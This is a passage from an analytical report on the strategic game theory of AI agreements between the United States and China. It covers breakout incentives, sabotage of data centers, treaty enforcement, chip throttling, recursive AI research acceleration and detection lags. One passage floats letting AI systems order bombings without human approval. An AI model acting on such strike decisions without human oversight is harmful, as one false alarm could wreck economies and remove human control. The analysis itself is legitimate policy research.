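A 25 percent chance adds little deterrence in the running example. If A believed B had that chance of stopping any given breakout, the highest p at which a very patient A keeps the agreement would rise only from 22 to 30 percent. The figures are one researcher's judgment, and a government that thought the premises nearly certain would reach a very different conclusion.

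Preparing for MAIM would also mean giving up some protections. Delaney says that those who want it to work should favor data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They should also stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor the work and disrupt it without missiles. Weaker security would also make the models easier to steal. Those who would rather the United States raced should favor hardened sites and a public promise of severe retaliation. Delaney thinks the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment without a slowdown, and how much worse the future would be if the United States had to share it with China.

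### A shift in power too large to bargain over

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why a state might attack a rising rival even when both would be better off with a settlement. A settlement depends on promises, and a state that is about to become much stronger cannot bind itself to keep them afterwards. If the shift in power is rapid, and larger than what the two sides would gain by bargaining instead of fighting, the rising state cannot offer enough today to make up for what the declining state is about to lose, so the declining state does better to attack while it still can.

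In the running example, suppose that A is preparing a breakout that is certain to succeed, and that B can stop it at no risk. If B stops it, both return to ordinary racing, which is worth 1 a year to B. If B does nothing, it gets 0 a year once A has won. A could offer B a bribe to do nothing, but B would be foolish to accept a promise of later payments, because nobody could force A to pay after it had won. The most A could offer immediately is 6, which is everything the two would earn in a year of restraint. At δ = 0.8, a future of racing is worth 5 to B, so B would accept a bribe of 6. At δ = 0.9, that future is worth 10, so B would refuse any bribe A could offer. The same is true whenever δ is above 5/6.

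Patience therefore makes B's threat to intervene more believable, even though it did nothing to restrain A above the threshold. The speed of the shift also matters, because if A's power grew gradually, A could compensate B in stages, and at each stage B would still be strong enough to object if A stopped doing so.

B might strike an A that had kept every term of the agreement if B became convinced that A would soon be able to break out and would be unable to resist doing so. A could try to reassure B by limiting in advance what it could do with its lead. Delaney suggests that the United States could build into its models a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, or against helping to build a new AI without that rule. But he doubts that anything the United States did beforehand would really bind it once it had won, and he thinks it might not want to restrict itself that much.

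### After the proof, nothing

Powell's argument is about states that know what is coming and act on it. Fred Iklé, who later became a senior official in the US Defense Department, was less confident that governments would act. In *After Detection—What?* (1961), an essay on nuclear arms control, he argued that negotiators thought too much about catching violators and too little about what would follow. A government tempted to cheat will consider what it would lose if caught, which may be very little. The evidence may be open to dispute. Leaders who championed the treaty may not want to admit that it has failed, and voters may not want to pay for a response.

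In March 1935, for example, Germany announced that it had an air force and would conscript an army, both of which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. Other governments therefore did not have to uncover the violations themselves. Britain protested, but three months later it signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 percent the size of Britain's, well beyond the treaty's limits.

Iklé's question can be put to B in the example. Suppose that sabotage would certainly stop A's breakout, but that it has a chance e of starting a war that B considers as bad as a disaster, or −10 a year. Sabotage is then worth (1 − e) − 10e, or 1 − 11e, to a patient B. If B does nothing, it gets 0 a year when the breakout succeeds and 1 when it fails, so doing nothing is worth 1 − p. B should act only if

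p > 11e.

B can accept up to a 9 percent risk of war if the breakout is certain to succeed, 4.5 percent if its chance of success (p) is 50 percent, and less than 1 percent if p is 10 percent. Early in a breakout, the project may still fail by itself, so B finds a dangerous response hardest to justify when the project is probably easiest to stop. If B waits until it is sure the breakout will succeed, A may have hardened its sites or copied its models elsewhere by then.

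Fear of an AI disaster would make B much more willing to act. If a decisive breakout had a 35 percent chance of ending in a disaster that B also valued at −10 a year, doing nothing would be worth 1 − 4.5p to B. At p = 50 percent, B could accept up to a 20 percent risk of war, more than four times the earlier limit. A danger that both sides share therefore discourages the cheater directly and also strengthens B's threat of sabotage.

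### A treaty that permits sabotage

A treaty could lower the risk of war by specifying in advance when sabotage is legitimate. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². An executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

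A party that suspects another of a violation first sends it a complaint, which the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge and five days to answer. The council can then order an inspection, and the accused must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up its chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

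The inspections look like the weakest part, because the council can approve one only by consensus. If China suspected an American laboratory, the United States could block the inspection, and China could do the same if the roles were reversed. A refusal would look suspicious, but inspectors still could not enter. The inspected party must also approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless the council changes the limit. Such limits can be hard to negotiate. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban could be summed up in one number, the inspections each side would accept per year.

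Any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take Protective Actions without the council's prior approval, provided they are necessary, proportionate and a last resort. In an emergency, it may act without trying sanctions first. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The other parties promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression or retaliate against it.

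That promise is the main way the draft adds credibility, since it is meant to reduce e, the risk of war that might keep B from acting. It would probably help most with bystanders, because the country whose data centers B was bombing would already have broken the rest of the agreement, and B could hardly count on it to keep this part.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases partly answer Iklé, because governments did act on suspected violations. But neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, and both were far weaker than their attackers. None of these cases involved one great power bombing another's laboratories.

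Scher and colleagues also recognize a trade-off between keeping today's AI and having time to act. Their agreement lets existing data centers keep running, so a government that decided to cheat openly might need little time to build superintelligence. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheating government might need a decade or more to rebuild, and the others would have ample time to respond. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to preserve the benefits of existing AI, trusting good verification and political will to compensate for the shorter response time.

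### Data centers as hostages

Another plan would have each side build its data centers where the other can destroy them. *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends a scenario called Plan A. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the scenario in a video and podcast, say the slowdown would keep "the whole thing reversible". If the deal collapses, the parties can disable or destroy the computing capacity they have built under it.

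The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a sympathetic critique, explains how it would work. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and their chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would put its data centers in Canada, and their chips would depend on messages from the United States. If either country cheated, the other would stop sending messages and destroy the cheater's data centers.

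The plan needs such a drastic remedy because it pauses progress in AI software while the stock of chips continues to grow. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the plan's contributors, defends growth in computing power while a deal is working, but recommends that the parties prepare to control it if the deal breaks down. More computing power lets developers use large models whose reasoning people can read, which is probably safer than making small ones more capable. But more computing power would also make a breakout much faster. Forethought reports the project's estimate that each tenfold increase speeds up runaway progress about fivefold. The stock grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so a breakout that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

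The other side would therefore have to detect the breach and act within days or even hours. It could cut off the messages almost immediately if the cheater had not secretly disabled the mechanism, but bombing might take longer, especially if the cheater sent troops to defend its data centers. Forethought suggests keeping each country's military well away from the data centers.

Forethought's greatest worry is that the injured side would choose not to act. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centers, the United States would destroy the Chinese ones in return. They would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. By then, these would make up most of the physical economy. If China did nothing, it would keep all of this and could join the race. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical post, similarly notes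 that each side can destroy the other's computing capacity only if it is willing to lose its own.

Forethought thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons counts against the plan. Under mutual assured destruction, neither country launches its missiles, because the other would launch in return. By the same logic, neither would attack the other's data centers, even after a breach.

The running example gives the same result. Suppose mutual destruction leaves B with −2 a year, the value used earlier for a complete break in relations, and A's breakout is certain to succeed if B does nothing. If a successful breakout carries no risk of disaster, B gets 0 a year by doing nothing, so it lets A win. B prefers mutual destruction only if it thinks a successful breakout has more than a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster. If the breakout has only an even chance of success, that chance of disaster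 must exceed 50 percent. Forethought likewise concludes that the threat is credible only while both governments are firmly convinced that a fast breakout could end in an AI takeover, and that conviction may not last, because presidents and public opinion change.

The threat would also be more believable from the United States than from China. In the scenario, each country stores some chips out of the other's reach, and the United States has far more in storage. Forethought calculates that mutual destruction would reduce China's computing power from about half of America's to about a tenth. By carrying out the threat, China would ruin its chances in the race that followed, and the American cheater might already have copied its improved models to safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the scenario follows an America that makes only good choices, so it is a weak test of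 what less determined leaders would do.

Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could order the bombing without human approval. That would prevent hesitation, but a single false alarm could then destroy most of two economies.

Forethought leans towards a different plan, in which the parties stop building chips and factories and let software improve slowly. Breakouts would be slower and there would be less to destroy. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and Forethought isn't certain which plan is safer. It argues for starting with software because the parties could add chips later, whereas few governments would agree to scrap chips they had already paid for.

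### Throttling instead of bombing

Economic pressure is slower than sabotage but much less likely to start a war. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to bring about a deal that binds both countries. Throttling would probably mean restricting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

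The threat to throttle China's chip supply makes the alternative to an agreement worse for China. If throttling cut China's gain from an ordinary race from 1 a year to 0, restraint would give it 3 a year more than racing, instead of 2. China would then lose more if a breakout failed, so p*, the chance of success above which a breakout is worth attempting, would rise from 22 to 30 percent. Like any punishment, the threat cannot deter a China that is sure of winning. Throttling can also lower p, the actual chance of success, but only if it starts well before a breakout, because a developer can use the chips it already has for months or years after the supply stops.

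The United States could impose new controls alone and fairly quickly. Whether it would is less certain, because American chipmakers would lose sales immediately while the benefit is distant. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against controls on its chips. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as caught between technology deals with China and strict enforcement of controls, and predicted a middle course. China may therefore suspect that Washington would bargain the controls away.

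China can also retaliate. According to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, China has made itself less dependent on the American market and has shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets for leverage. An American president who threatened throttling would have to accept shortages at home, although these would do far less harm than a war over data centers.

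## Would a lead in automated AI research become permanent dominance?

A breakout brings permanent dominance only if three things happen in turn: automation greatly speeds up AI research, the speed-up widens the cheater's lead, and the lead becomes lasting power over rivals. In the running example, p is the chance that all three happen. If A puts each at 60 percent, given that the earlier ones have happened, p is 21.6 percent, just below the threshold of 2/9 (about 22.2 percent) above which a very patient A breaks out. No step has to be certain for p to exceed the threshold, but a much lower chance at any one step would bring p well below it.

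### When research on AI feeds on itself

When AI systems improve AI software, the same chips can run more or better automated researchers. But discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists describe the balance between these two effects with a number called the returns to research effort, or r. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper by academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic among others, show how it works.

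Let Q be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labor. Q then grows at a rate proportional to

E^λ / Q^β,

where λ reflects how much a larger workforce helps and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in step with Q, and r is λ/β. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1. If r is below 1, progress slows down, even with no humans in the loop to delay it.

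Chan and colleagues use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r, which are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. With the average estimates (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), each doubling of Q takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After about 17 months, research is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If λ were 0.7 and β were 1, the first three doublings would instead take 4.5, 5.5 and 6.8 months.

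The data cannot yet rule out the slower case. In two of the three areas, the 90 percent range for r includes values below 1, and the widest range runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The estimates also come from years in which companies were adding chips rapidly, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to better ideas may have depended on more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the first stage of training, so the true r could be higher.

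Chips may be the tightest limit on automated AI research, since researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates how well research labor can substitute for chips. In one of its models, the two are good substitutes, and AI progress could take off on a fixed stock of hardware. The other model accounts for experiments growing along with the largest training runs. In that model, labor hardly substitutes for chips, and a million extra automated researchers would mostly be waiting for hardware to run their experiments. Chan and colleagues think the answer depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work at full scale, which they say is unsettled.

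Progress can also speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall by half and then stop falling. A developer in a growth spurt might easily mistake it for the start of much larger gains.

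### The acceleration by late 2026

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes what METR's staff found during eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, when they studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Since October 2025, the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Improvement is measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the speedup, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it.

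The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and it covers only well-specified tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust. According to Bot Mutiny, METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

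Other evidence also suggests that something has changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, mostly because of models that reason step by step before answering. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that AI completed 1 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August.

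Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for overall progress to double (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Because some progress comes from adding chips, she estimates that software research must go two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter about equally, labor has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the figure to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

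Cotra treats this as a warning, since AI that already multiplies labor tenfold may soon multiply it much more. But her calculation also shows that when experiments don't speed up too, ten times the labor yields only about twice the progress, and the labor multiple has to keep rising just to maintain that pace.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate roughly that the feedback could sustain itself with no growth in chips or human staff only if each extra point on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain in productivity by the spring of 2026. Even taken at face value, that is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

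The twelvefold gain that staff now report would exceed this, but it isn't directly comparable because it comes from newer and stronger models. Working twelve times as fast also doesn't produce twelve times as much research if the experiments take as long as before. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

For a breakout, the pace of research with a fixed supply of chips matters more than the pace Anthropic reached in 2026 while its supply was growing. A government that broke an agreement in secret could hardly order a million new chips unnoticed, and one that broke it openly might find no sellers. The evidence makes a large speed-up from automated AI research likely, but there is much less evidence about how far that speed-up would go in a developer's existing data centers.

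### Six months ahead at five times the speed

Suppose A is six months ahead of B when A automates its research, and the research then runs five times as fast. By Cotra's square rule, a fivefold speedup would take about 25 times the original research labor, well above her estimate for Anthropic today. Six months later, B reaches the level at which A automated and automates its own research. By then, A has made 30 months of progress at the old pace.

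What happens next depends on B's speed. The table measures progress in months at the old pace, starting from the level at which each side automates.

| Months since A automated | A's progress | B's progress if it also runs five times as fast | B's progress if it runs only three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 6 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 60 | 30 | 18 |
| 18 | 90 | 60 | 36 |

If B speeds up as much as A did, the gap stays at 30 months of ordinary progress. B is still six months behind by the calendar, because it also covers 30 months of progress in six. If B runs only three times as fast as the ordinary pace, it falls further behind on both measures. At month 18 the gap is 54 months of ordinary progress, and B will need another 18 months to reach the level A has already reached.

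Both ways of measuring the lead matter. The gap in progress determines how much better A's systems are than B's on a given day, and therefore whether A could win a confrontation. The calendar gap determines how long A has to act before B has systems as good as A's current ones, so even a lead equal to five years of technical progress would be of little use if it lasted only an afternoon.

If the feedback strengthens over time, one side's advantage can grow even though its lead in months stays the same. Suppose both sides follow the accelerating path in Chan and colleagues' calculation, with B starting six months after A. When B starts, A's software is about 2.6 times as good as B's. Eleven months later, B is still six months behind, but A's software is about 50 times as good, so the same chips could run about 50 times as many automated researchers. If r is below 1, the six-month gap matters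 less over time.

### What widens the gap and what closes it

Two developers with similar software might not speed up equally, most obviously because the one with more chips can run more automated researchers and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. They also cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Better models can also earn more money to buy more chips, so a commercial leader may be able to turn a small advantage into a larger one.

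Theft can shrink a lead overnight. In the slower case in the table, B could steal A's model at month 12 and wipe out a gap of 42 months of ordinary progress. But if A still advanced at five times the ordinary rate and B at three times, the gap would grow by two months every month and reach 24 months within a year, so B would have to keep stealing. Delaney thinks that if China could keep stealing unprotected models well into an intelligence explosion, the United States might never build a large lead, though he adds that China's shortage of chips might leave it uncompetitive even with the same models.

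A follower can also learn from what a leader publishes or sells. It may not know exactly how the leader built a better model, but it knows that someone has, and it can avoid some dead ends. Secrecy protects a leader from this, but the leader gives up revenue and customer feedback. A government project that never had customers would lose less by keeping its work secret.

So far, the forces that narrow a lead have roughly kept up with those that widen it. Google DeepMind had the top score on Epoch AI's index in November 2025, OpenAI had it from December to the following spring, and Anthropic had it in June 2026. The top score rose by about 12.5 points between August 2025 and June 2026. Claude Fable 5 took the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point, which was under a month's progress at that pace and well within the margin of error.

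The gap between the United States and China is larger but also measured in months. Amodei put it at six to twelve months. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, said the V4 model it released in April was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. DeepSeek had an obvious interest in a small number, and Amodei, who wants tight controls on chips, may prefer a number that makes the lead look worth protecting. A May 2026 analysis that Chan and colleagues cite found that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four months.

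These comparisons cover models that companies have released, which is a serious weakness here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one jump followed by steady progress, and that the continuing acceleration becomes clear only when METR adds the internal models. A developer that kept its best model to itself could be six months further ahead than outsiders believed.

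No one has yet seen what happens to a gap once one side has fully automated its research and the other hasn't. The leading American companies have been automating at roughly the same time, and in that case a lead stays constant in calendar time. China looks more like the last column of the table, with similar ideas and fewer chips. The second link therefore seems more likely to hold between the United States and China than between two American laboratories. It also depends on who cheats, because the United States would start with a lead, while China would first have to overtake it.

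### Decisive is not the same as cheap

Delaney separates two kinds of advantage that writers about AI often conflate. A state with a decisive strategic advantage has a negligible chance of failing to get what it wants from any adversary. A state with an overwhelming strategic advantage can get what it wants with negligible loss to itself. The United States might have only a decisive advantage. It could be sure of defeating China and still prefer not to, because a confrontation would divert resources from a booming economy, end profitable trade and put American cities at risk if any Chinese warheads survived.

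The distinction changes what A can expect to gain from a breakout. The running example's value of W = 10 a year fits an overwhelming advantage, which A can simply enjoy. With a merely decisive advantage, A must either accept losses to use it or settle for less. If A settled for a commercial and military lead worth 5 a year and left B alone, the threshold probability p* would rise from 22 to 50 percent.

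Even great superiority may not bring control. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to install or keep the governments it wanted. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have driven off outsiders who tried to make contact.

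These cases are good evidence against the idea that a better AI would let one country run the world as it likes, but weaker evidence that retaliation still works. None of those opponents could stop the United States from developing any technology it wanted, and a cheater that only wanted to be safe from punishment would not need to govern anyone.

### Factories are slower than software

A lead in AI software becomes military power only after somebody uses it to design, build and deploy something. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that steps such as making better chips involve physical work, which AI cannot speed up without limit. Chan and colleagues add that running scientific experiments and setting up supply chains for unusual materials also take time. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in work that a computer can check quickly, such as mathematics and software,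 while messier fields lag behind. An AI that was superhuman at improving AI might therefore be only moderately useful to a military for some time.

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead was the Gulf War, in which one side's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of the other's. The six-month lead in the table gives A only two and a half years of extra AI progress. To gain 20 years in six months, A's research would have to run 40 times as fast. Even then, A's weapons laboratories would have to turn that AI progress into better weapons at the pace of their own experiments.

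A fortyfold speed-up may be possible. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer's chips could run an automated workforce equal to at least two million top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. If this increased research labor a thousandfold, Cotra's square rule implies that research would be about 30 times as fast. But this assumes that AI can do every part of the job at expert level, and that the developer has enough chips left for the experiments.

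Slow construction delays A's window but doesn't necessarily shorten it. Suppose a network for tracking submarines takes three years to build, and AI can't speed that up. If A designs its network six months before B designs a counter, and the counter also takes three years to build, A still gets a six-month window. During construction, B can see the work, steal the plans or add to its forces, so the delay favors B unless A can keep the project secret.

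Cyberattacks are the main exception, because they need no factories. Chan and colleagues say a modest lead could become decisive in cyberspace. A state six months ahead might be able to break into almost any network its rival used, and it could start as soon as its software was ready.

### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

The third link is weakest where the rival has nuclear weapons that can survive an attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of papers, the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI would not give anyone a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defense against one. The attacker would have to solve an extremely complex problem without testing its solution in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons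 unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. In Fearon's view, even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade such a rival.

Disabling nearly all of a rival's warheads is not enough. Suppose B has 300 warheads and A has a 99 percent chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. On average three survive, and the chance that none does is only about 5 percent. Delaney is even more doubtful about schemes such as jamming missile launchers with swarms of tiny drones, and thinks dozens of warheads might remain usable.

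Several layers of defense would improve A's odds considerably. If missile defenses also stopped nine out of ten surviving warheads, the chance that nothing got through would rise to about 74 percent. Aschenbrenner's case relies on this sort of combination. Failures might not be independent, though, since one flaw in B's command network could disable every warhead and one mistake in A's plan could leave them all working.

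A would still have a one-in-four chance of suffering a nuclear attack. If A values an attack at −10 a year, the same as an AI disaster, the value of a breakout that requires a first strike falls from 10 to 4.8 a year. The threshold p* then rises to 53 percent. The government would also be relying on probabilities from its own simulations, and perhaps from an AI it had hurriedly built a few months earlier.

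Karl Mueller argues in the same RAND collection that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whatever it can actually do. If B's leaders wrongly believed that A was about to disarm them, they might attack first, even though A never had the advantage they feared.

### Winning without a first strike

The strongest argument for permanent dominance is that a leading state could achieve it gradually, without a disarming strike. Nuclear weapons deter invasion and nuclear attack, but they are poorly suited to deterring sabotage that appears as unexplained faults in a data center. Delaney describes how a state with a large enough lead could interfere with its rivals' AI projects while it gained an economic advantage, then an industrial one, and eventually a military one. No single step would justify a nuclear war. A rival would keep its warheads and its seat at summits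 but lose influence each year.

This route also answers the objection that leads close by themselves, because B can catch up by copying or buying more chips only if A allows it. A six-month lead may be too short for A to defeat a great power, but it might be long enough for A to damage B's training runs, corrupt its data and shut out its spies, which would extend the lead to a year. A could then use the additional six months to do the same again.

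Such sabotage takes years, and one bad failure could ruin the effort. B would probably notice eventually that its projects kept going wrong. It could then disconnect its research from outside networks, go back to older methods, or threaten the data centers that A's lead depends on. Each act of sabotage against a nuclear power would also carry some risk of escalation. And if B's nuclear force survives, B can add warheads or change how it hides them more easily than A can rework a plan to destroy them all, since B needs only a few weapons to get through.

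The two arguments concern somewhat different outcomes. Fearon makes a strong case that A could not safely conquer or disarm B within a few years of a breakout. The other side makes a reasonable case that A could stay ahead without doing either. But staying ahead is worth less to A than conquering or disarming B, at least at first, and is less certain to last. If A's payoff settled at 4 a year, for example, p* would be 67 percent.

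### The monopoly that lasted four years

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. This monopoly is the closest historical parallel to a breakout, and it ended in parity. Mateusz notes that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki revealed what the new weapons could do and led the Soviet Union to build its own. The Soviet government tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin during the monopoly, then ended it by testing a bomb in August 1949.

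The American government could have tried to make its nuclear monopoly permanent by threatening or attacking the Soviet program, and some prominent people urged it to. It didn't, partly because it had few bombs and a war would have been terrible even if it won, and partly because few Americans wanted another war so soon. In Delaney's terms, the United States was far from having an overwhelming advantage and probably did not have a decisive one.

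If A's dominance in the running example had a 25 percent chance each year of collapsing into an ordinary race, it would last four years on average. At δ = 0.9, A would then keep the agreement as long as the breakout's chance of success, p, was no higher than 64 percent, up from 20 percent. At δ = 0.95, A would keep it even if the breakout was certain to succeed.

The American lead in atomic weapons did not compound while the Soviet Union caught up, because atomic bombs did not help physicists design better bombs. A lead in automated AI research could compound, and this difference matters most to those who fear a breakout. An AI developer that was alone at the frontier for four years, with research running five times as fast, would gain 20 years of ordinary progress. It would also have better tools for catching spies and monitoring its rival.

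But better technology doesn't obviously make a government less reluctant to use its advantage. The United States had a nuclear monopoly and a hostile rival from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack. To act differently, a future government with a lead in AI would have to be more ruthless or have a much easier way of keeping others down. AI may provide that easier way, so although 1945–49 shows that a monopoly need not last, it is weaker evidence that one cannot last.

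### Which findings would push p past 2/9

If A puts the first two links at 80 percent each, p exceeds 2/9 once the third reaches about 35 percent. Against a country with well-protected nuclear forces, the third link looks less likely than that today, at least if it means dominance within a few years and without a nuclear war. Nuclear forces are not a factor between two companies. The second link is the doubtful one in that case, because the leading companies are so close together. A company that did pull away would still be subject to a government.

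For the first link, p would rise if developers showed that small experiments reliably predict what works in the largest models, or if each additional point on the Epoch index raised research productivity by more than 15 percent without extra chips. It would fall if progress at companies with heavily automated research slowed whenever their chip supply slowed. Data on how each company divides its chips between experiments and automated researchers would help most, but Cunningham and colleagues found none on the share that goes to automated researchers.

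The evidence to watch for on the second link is a lead that grows, measured in months, after one developer automates AI research. p should go up if the same developer kept the best internal models for a year while its rivals fell from two months behind to six. It should go down if stolen or open models kept arriving within four months of the best closed ones and ran nearly as well on the chips available to rivals.

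The third link would look much stronger if someone could track missile submarines continuously across an ocean, or intercept nearly all of a large salvo with realistic decoys. A long, covert sabotage campaign that held back a major power's AI would be even stronger evidence, because it would need no first strike. Evidence that nuclear powers could restore their deterrents within months, by adding decoys and isolating their command systems, would lower p. So would a few more years in which AI transformed software and mathematics while weapons still took as long to build as they do now.

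## Can a breakout be detected and answered in time?

A response to a breakout works only if it takes effect before the breakout succeeds. The time between a breach and its discovery (the monitoring lag) plus the time needed to respond must therefore be shorter than the time the breakout takes.

Suppose that A's breakout is certain to succeed unless B interrupts it. B takes three months on average to discover it, with the same chance of discovery in every week that it remains hidden. B then needs one month to respond, whether by sabotage or by racing hard enough to keep A from pulling away. A breakout that takes T months escapes if B still hasn't noticed it a month before the end, which has a probability of

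e^(−(T − 1)/3).

A 12-month breakout succeeds 2.6 percent of the time, and a 4-month one 37 percent. A very patient A breaks out if its chance of success is above 2/9 (about 22 percent), so B's monitoring deters it only if the breakout takes at least about 5.5 months.

| Length of the breakout | Longest average detection time that deters A if B responds in 1 month | If B responds in 3 months |
|---|---|---|
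| 12 months | 7.3 months | 6.0 months |
| 6 months | 3.3 months | 2.0 months |
| 4 months | 2.0 months | 20 days |
| 2 months | 20 days | None |

Two extra months of hesitation make little difference if a breakout takes a year, but they make monitoring useless if it takes two months. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2033 a breakout might take only two weeks, so a one-month response would always come too late. Even if B could respond instantly, it would have to discover such a breakout within about nine days on average.

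Assuming a constant chance of discovery probably overstates B's chances early on, when a breakout may involve only a few researchers changing what existing chips do. If B could see nothing for the first two months, a six-month breakout would escape as often as a four-month one does in the example.

### How long a lag can pacing survive?

Fudenberg and Koh also study a version of their pacing model with a fixed lag, L, between developing an AI model and deploying it. Until the AI model is deployed, the rival cannot see it, and it neither earns money nor creates danger. A firm that secretly races can therefore build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts, where g is the speed of safety progress. Both firms have the same top speed, so the rival cannot close that gap by racing.

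If the danger is constant at a rate of λ, their formula for the value of cheating simplifies to

B(L) = (1 − x)/(r − α + βg + λ) + x/(r − α + β + λ),

where x = e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)L) and r is the discount rate. As before, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The first fraction, without the factor 1 − x, is what cheating would be worth if the rival never noticed. The second, without the factor x, is what it would be worth if the rival noticed immediately. A longer lag shifts weight from the second to the first. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), so it survives only if B(L) is no higher than that.

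If α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, pacing is worth 0.4. When λ is 0.8, cheating is worth 0.36 if the rival notices immediately and 0.43 if it never does. Cheating and pacing are worth the same if the rival takes about 0.35 time units to notice.

| Danger (λ) | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

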